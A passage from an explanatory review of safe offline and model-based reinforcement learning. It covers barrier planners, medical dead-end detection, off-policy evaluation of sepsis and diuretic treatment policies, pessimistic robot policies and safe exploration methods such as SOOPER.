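Younger compared this planner with two sampling planners, MPPI and CEM, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. MPPI and CEM used the same world model and barrier as the new planner, and drew 128 times as many samples in the same computing time. Over 240 paired episodes, the new planner committed a violation in 21% and each of the others in 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all six world models trained for ten-step plans, the difference was less than one percentage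 point. Without its sampled starting plan, the new planner had a violation rate of 58%.

The size of the buffer mattered more than the type of planner. On the easier task, widening the buffer from 0 to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57% to 7%, while the return fell from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On the more crowded task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. At that size, the planner often found no plan that satisfied the barrier constraint.

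The barrier also gives warning of violations. With a buffer of at least 0.1 metres, a violation followed within ten steps after 0.04% of the plans that met the barrier and 3% of those that did not. More than nine in ten violations came after a plan that had failed the barrier. The robot carried out these plans anyway because the planner has no fallback. Younger proposes adding one, which could, for example, halt the robot under a rule like UNISafe's.

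### Medical dead-ends

Hospital records contain failures, because some patients die. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use those deaths to identify treatments to avoid. They consider this more realistic with limited data than finding the best treatment. A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die regardless of treatment. A *rescue state* is one from which the right treatments are certain to lead to recovery.

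Their method learns two value functions without discounting. The first, Q_D, gives −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. The second, Q_R, gives 1 for recovery and serves as a check. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

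If at least 80% of patients die after a treatment, even with the best later care, the policy may choose that treatment with a probability of at most 0.2. With exact values of Q_D, the probability of choosing each treatment provably stays within the limit set by its risk of leading to a dead-end or immediate death. This guarantee does not hold for estimated values. For deteriorating patients on the ward, the recorded frequencies give limits of 0.5 for treatment a, 0.6 for b and 1 for c, so c, the least tested treatment, is unrestricted. In a dead-end, every limit is 0 and no policy can comply, so the rule is useful only before a patient reaches one.

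Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on intensive-care records from 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They raise a red flag when the median Q_D across treatments falls below −0.25 and the median Q_R falls below 0.75. These thresholds best separated survivors from non-survivors, but a Q_D of −0.25 is far from −1, the theoretical value when death is unavoidable, so a red flag indicates only a high risk of death.

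In the test group, about 92 of the 282 patients who died (32.6%) had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 13 of the 2,660 who survived (0.5%). Roughly one in eight patients with a red flag lasting that long therefore survived. The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients a day before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

It is harder to tell whether those treatments did harm. Doctors treat sicker patients more heavily, so confounding can make a helpful drug look dangerous here too. "Death" in this study also includes cases where a patient asked for treatment to stop or staff disconnected life support. If doctors usually give up in a certain state, that state will look hopeless in the data even if further treatment could have helped. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to withhold care, and did not test the method on another hospital's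 data.

### What the record must contain

| Design | Logged failures | Other requirements | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Not needed in advance, but training may cause them | Real episodes with measured costs | Real costs, with high probability, for finitely many states and the large theoretical penalty |
| PROCO | Not needed, though up to 100 help to check the cost function | A written description of unsafe states | Recognition of infeasible states, if the ensemble contains the true dynamics |
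| UNISafe | Needed for known hazards only | Held-out runs of the ordinary kind | The rate of false alarms on runs like those in the record |
| Barrier planner | Needed | The distance to the nearest violation at every step | Certified plans meet the barrier in the model |
| Dead-end discovery | Needed | Recorded recoveries | Limits on dangerous treatments, if the values are exact |

The barrier planner's data contained many failures; on the more crowded task, only 329 of 3,442 recorded runs reached their full length without a violation. If a log from careful drivers contains no crashes, it doesn't meet the barrier planner's assumptions, and dead-end discovery can't learn from it. PROCO could label any position off the road as unsafe, but its world model would still have to predict correctly which manoeuvres take the lorry there. UNISafe would reject a violent swerve only if its networks disagreed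 about the outcome.

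## Testing the policy before and during use

These guarantees depend on conditions that recorded data can't confirm, such as the ensemble containing the true dynamics. A hospital therefore needs a separate estimate of how well a policy will perform before using it on patients. *Off-policy evaluation* computes this estimate from recorded decisions that other people made. Designers can also use it to compare settings such as λ without running trials.

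### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded cases so that they resemble what the new policy would produce. Each case gets a weight w, which is the product over its steps of

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the behaviour policy takes it)

The weighted version of the method then averages the returns G:

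estimated value = Σ wⱼ · Gⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For deteriorating patients on the ward, evaluating "give b" assigns a weight of 92/40 = 2.3 to each of the 40 patients who received b, and 0 to everyone else. Since 24 of the 40 recovered, the estimate is 0.6. Evaluating "give c" assigns a weight of 46 to each of the two patients who received c. Both recovered, so the estimate is 1.0.

The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally reliable estimate. It is 40 for b and 2 for c. The estimate for c is as inflated as the world model's, but its low effective sample size shows that it is unreliable.

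Weights multiply from step to step, so the effective sample size falls quickly as stays get longer. If doctors independently choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, only 6% of eight-step stays match the policy throughout. Only 1% still match after 13 steps, which is about the average length of a stay in ICU-Sepsis. Researchers often soften the policy, for example by giving the recommended treatment a probability of 99% instead of 100%, so that stays that nearly match still get some weight. They usually also need to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the record.

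*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) learns the policy's values by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

on recorded steps. The sum follows the policy under test and contains no maximum, so the update doesn't seek out overestimates. It still relies on bootstrapping, and it needs values for actions that the record may not cover.

The third option is to run the policy in a world model. The model that trained the policy is a poor test, because the planner chose the policy for its high score in that model. On the ward, the model predicted that everyone who received c would survive, and running it again gives the same prediction. FQE and importance sampling also return 1.0 for c if they use the same record.

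Fresh data make the test more independent. Of the next 92 deteriorating patients, about two would receive c. If c saves three in ten, there is only a 9% chance of seeing two recoveries again. But data on new patients from the same hospital will still lack any variable that the hospital never records. Oberst and Sontag's flawed sepsis policy looked better than the doctors both in the learned model and under importance sampling.

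Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well these methods rank policies. They trained 96 policies on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, varying the size of the networks and the length of training, and evaluated each on 10,000 separate simulated stays. They then compared the rankings with the policies' true values:

| Evaluation method | Rank correlation with true value |
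|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Separate world model | 0.66 |
| Importance sampling combined with FQE | 0.64 |
| The training algorithm's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

The world model scored nearly every policy close to 0 but ranked them in a reasonable order. A method can therefore be good enough for choosing between policies but useless for deciding whether the best one is safe to deploy.

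FQE is slow because it requires training new networks for every policy. Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to narrow 96 candidate policies to 24, then applied FQE only to those. This worked at least as well as FQE alone, except when there were only 500 stays to evaluate on.

The simulated doctors in the main test chose treatments at random, so the data covered every option well. Doctors in real hospitals don't choose this way. When Tang and Wiens switched to simulated doctors who usually chose the best treatment, the methods picked somewhat worse policies.

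### A clinical case: loop diuretics

Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove fluid, which helps patients whose lungs are filling with it. Doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this decision on 36,570 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. All the patients had come through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen on their first day.

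The policy decides once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a diuretic. Lee and colleagues trained it on 29,765 hospitalisations from 2015 to 2018 and kept the 6,805 from 2019 for the final test. They used a neural network and clustering to reduce 243 features to 60 states. They combined MOReL's pessimistic model with BCQ's limit on actions that doctors rarely took to compute the policy.

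They also took two precautions against results that depend on luck. First, they randomly split the training years into training and validation sets in ten different ways, and chose the settings, including the number of states and how to form them, that did well across all ten. Second, they had the policy defer to the doctors wherever the choice of treatment seems to make little difference.

The final policy defers in 36 of the 60 states. In 22 others it recommends what most doctors already did. In the remaining two it always recommends a diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time. These two states account for half of the daily decisions the policy would change.

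| Test patients | Hospitalisations | Estimated mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| Those who entered one of the two states | 2,152 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

The interval for all patients just includes zero. The result for the smaller group is stronger and corresponds to about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 for all patients, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from two states. With an effective sample size of 550, a mortality of 2.2% amounts to about 12 deaths, which is not much evidence.

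Another weakness of the comparison within the smaller group is that the policy's patients and the doctors' patients may not be equally ill, because earlier treatment can affect which patients enter the two states.

Policies that did not defer to doctors all had effective sample sizes below 10% of the validation data, too small for Lee and colleagues to evaluate them reliably. Deferring keeps the effective sample size high because each step where the policy copies the doctors multiplies the importance weight by 1. But staying close to the doctors' decisions also limits how much the policy can improve on them.

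Lee and colleagues also removed the other precautions and reported the worst policy that resulted. With one data split and one way of forming the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%. This shows how much an unlucky split can matter. But this comparison exaggerates the advantage of the full procedure, which produced only one policy, because the worst of several policies will usually look worse than a single policy.

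### What the retrospective estimate leaves open

Patients in the two states were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may be why doctors hesitated to give them diuretics. If doctors gave the drug mainly to the healthier patients in these states, those patients' better health would be a hidden confounder that made the drug look better than it is.

Suppose half the patients in such a state are sturdy, with a mortality of 2%, and half are frail, with a mortality of 6%. The drug has no effect on either group. Doctors give it to 55% of the sturdy patients and 15% of the frail ones, or 35% overall. Mortality is then 2.9% among treated patients and 4.0% in the whole state. Importance sampling would estimate that always treating lowers mortality by 1.1 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

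Lee and colleagues report similar improvements with three other evaluation methods, including FQE. This agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but all the methods use the same patients and recorded features, so they share this bias. The result also comes from one hospital and doesn't show how doctors would respond to the recommendations, and too many alerts can lead staff to ignore them all.

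Lee and colleagues regard the estimate as a way to decide which policies deserve a prospective study. It is useful for that because it helps identify which patients to study. A randomised trial would need about 1,800 patients per group to detect a fall from 3.8% to 2.2% with 80% power, by the standard formula. The hospital had 2,152 eligible stays in 2019, so it could recruit enough patients in under two years. Detecting a fall from 6.2% to 5.7% among all patients would need about 35,000 patients per group, or roughly ten years of admissions.

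### Pessimistic policies on real robots

Robots can usually try again after a fall, so robotics has more direct evidence about deployment. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* describes policies trained from fixed data with a model called RWM-U and then run on two robots, the ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid. RWM-U predicts 100-step rollouts by feeding its own predictions back in. Its five prediction networks share a memory of recent steps, and their disagreement sets the penalty.

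The strength of the penalty decided whether the robots walked:

| Penalty weight λ | Reward in the model | On the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | High | Collisions, or failure to walk |
| 1.0 | Rises steadily | Stable walking |
| 2.0 | Held back by the penalty | Standing still, or small ineffective movements |

Rewards in RWM-U alone could have favoured a weak penalty, so it took tests outside the model to find a suitable λ.

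A second experiment varied the mix of simulated and real data while keeping the total at one million steps. The policy that collected the real data scored 0.79 on the real ANYmal D robot, and a policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
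| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

Some real data helped, but more of it made the policy worse and increased failures, even with an uncertainty penalty. The paper attributes this to the lack of risky behaviour in the real recordings, whereas a simulated robot can fall as often as necessary. The real recordings also lack the simulator's labels for when a foot touches the ground.

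Testing in a world model can still save time if somebody checks its predictions against hardware. The company Runway did this for eight robot manipulation policies. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as promising, although Runway's staff were assessing their own product.

### Learning during use, with a known policy to fall back on

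Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine optimism and pessimism in one method, SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or an offline method, and learns a more ambitious one in the real world. Before each step, it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Here d is the cost allowed for the episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. As in CAP, each step's predicted cost includes a multiple of the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches d, the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

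Suppose a delivery robot has used 6 of its budget of 10, with no discounting. If the pessimistic estimate for a shortcut is 3, the robot may try it, because the total is 9. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. Unlike a fixed safety filter, this check becomes less restrictive as new data reduce the uncertainty.

The ambitious policy trains in the world model, with a reward bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty, so it can look for useful places to explore without endangering the real robot. A simulated episode ends wherever the check would switch to the cautious policy. The ambitious policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from that point. This encourages routes that yield more reward without triggering the check.

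Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit d in every training episode. They also show that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average loss per episode falls towards zero.

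The proof makes several assumptions:

- The noise in the dynamics is independent and Gaussian.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, within known limits.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The model's error bars always contain the true dynamics.
- The cautious policy meets the cost limit in every world that the initial data leave plausible.

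Two problems matter most in practice. If the first model omits a hazard, the cautious policy may be unsafe, and the check may underestimate the danger. The implementation also estimates uncertainty from how much neural networks disagree, which doesn't guarantee valid error bars.

SOOPER nevertheless kept average costs within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also did so when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances that violate the assumption about noise. In another test, they trained the cautious policy with MOPO on two million recorded steps, and SOOPER improved on that policy while staying within the limit.

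On hardware, SOOPER drove a small remote-controlled racing car, choosing an action 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, its average reward roughly doubled, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Five runs are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if none of the five runs broke the limit, the chance that a run does so could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

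*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a method with weaker guarantees on a robot arm. A world model predicts the next few steps, and a fallback recovery policy takes over if the model predicts a failure. The team first guided the arm through successes, failures and recoveries by remote control, which took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Over 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures than with the same learning method without the fallback.

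In simulation, the average reduction was 43.6%, but hundreds or thousands of episodes still ended in failure. Replacing the world model with a learned value function almost doubled the failures in a task with a rolling ball. Predicting ahead with the world model evidently helped, but only because Li and colleagues had deliberately recorded failures to train it on.

### Relaxing pessimism as data arrive

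On the ward, a count penalty with λ = 1 gives c a value of 0.29 and b a value of 0.44. Suppose the hospital runs a supervised trial of c on ten more patients. The added data shrinks the penalty on c, even though λ stays the same. If nine recover, c's record becomes 11 out of 12 and its penalised value rises to 0.63, so the planner switches to c. If three recover, the value falls to 0.13.

Good results with b don't justify lowering λ, because they provide no information about c. Someone has to decide which uncertain treatments are worth testing in a trial.

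*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against fixing one degree of caution before deployment. In its simulated robot tasks, a pessimistic policy adapted best when the task stayed the same, but an optimistic policy did better when gravity, friction and rewards changed.

The HiP3 method trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from those with the highest predicted reward to those that stay where the model is most certain. It tries them on the new task and keeps the best few. At each step, a simple learning rule picks one of them for the current state, based on the rewards each has earned in similar states. Only the chosen policy receives further training.

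After 100,000 steps of new experience, the average scores on twelve D4RL datasets were:

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, without the offline data | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |

Cal-QL and AWAC are model-free methods that start from the offline data. MBPO started from scratch and beat both on average, so a policy that starts with poor behavior can do worse than one trained from scratch if new experience is easy to collect.

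HiP3 can also rank its initial candidates with FQE instead of trying them out. On four of the changed tasks, this lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4. Ranking with FQE would suit a hospital better than trying out the candidates, but the rest of the method would still be unsuitable. HiP3's performance drops when the new training begins, and patients could die as a result. Its selection rule also learns from the reward at each step and has no limit on harm, so it could favour a policy that drives fast but crashes on rare occasions. SOOPER's approach is more suitable where failures are serious, because it relaxes caution only as uncertainty shrinks and keeps the cautious policy in reserve.

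### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The effective sample size is a small fraction of the test data | The policy differs too much from the recorded decisions for the estimate to be reliable |
| The only good score comes from the model that trained the policy | The policy exploits the model's errors |
| The recommendation changes with the data split or the grouping of states | The policy depends on chance features of the record |
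| Most of the benefit comes from cases where experts hesitated | The experts may have acted on something the record omits |
| Reward in the model rises together with uncertainty | The penalty is too weak |
| The policy hardly acts, or copies the record everywhere | The penalty is too strong |
| The fallback takes over more often as training continues | Conditions have changed, or the new policy keeps seeking out risky states |
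| Real costs or deaths exceed the predicted range | The model or its error bars are wrong, and the cautious policy may be unsafe too |
| Somebody proposes less caution because familiar actions have gone well | The new data contain no evidence about the unfamiliar ones |
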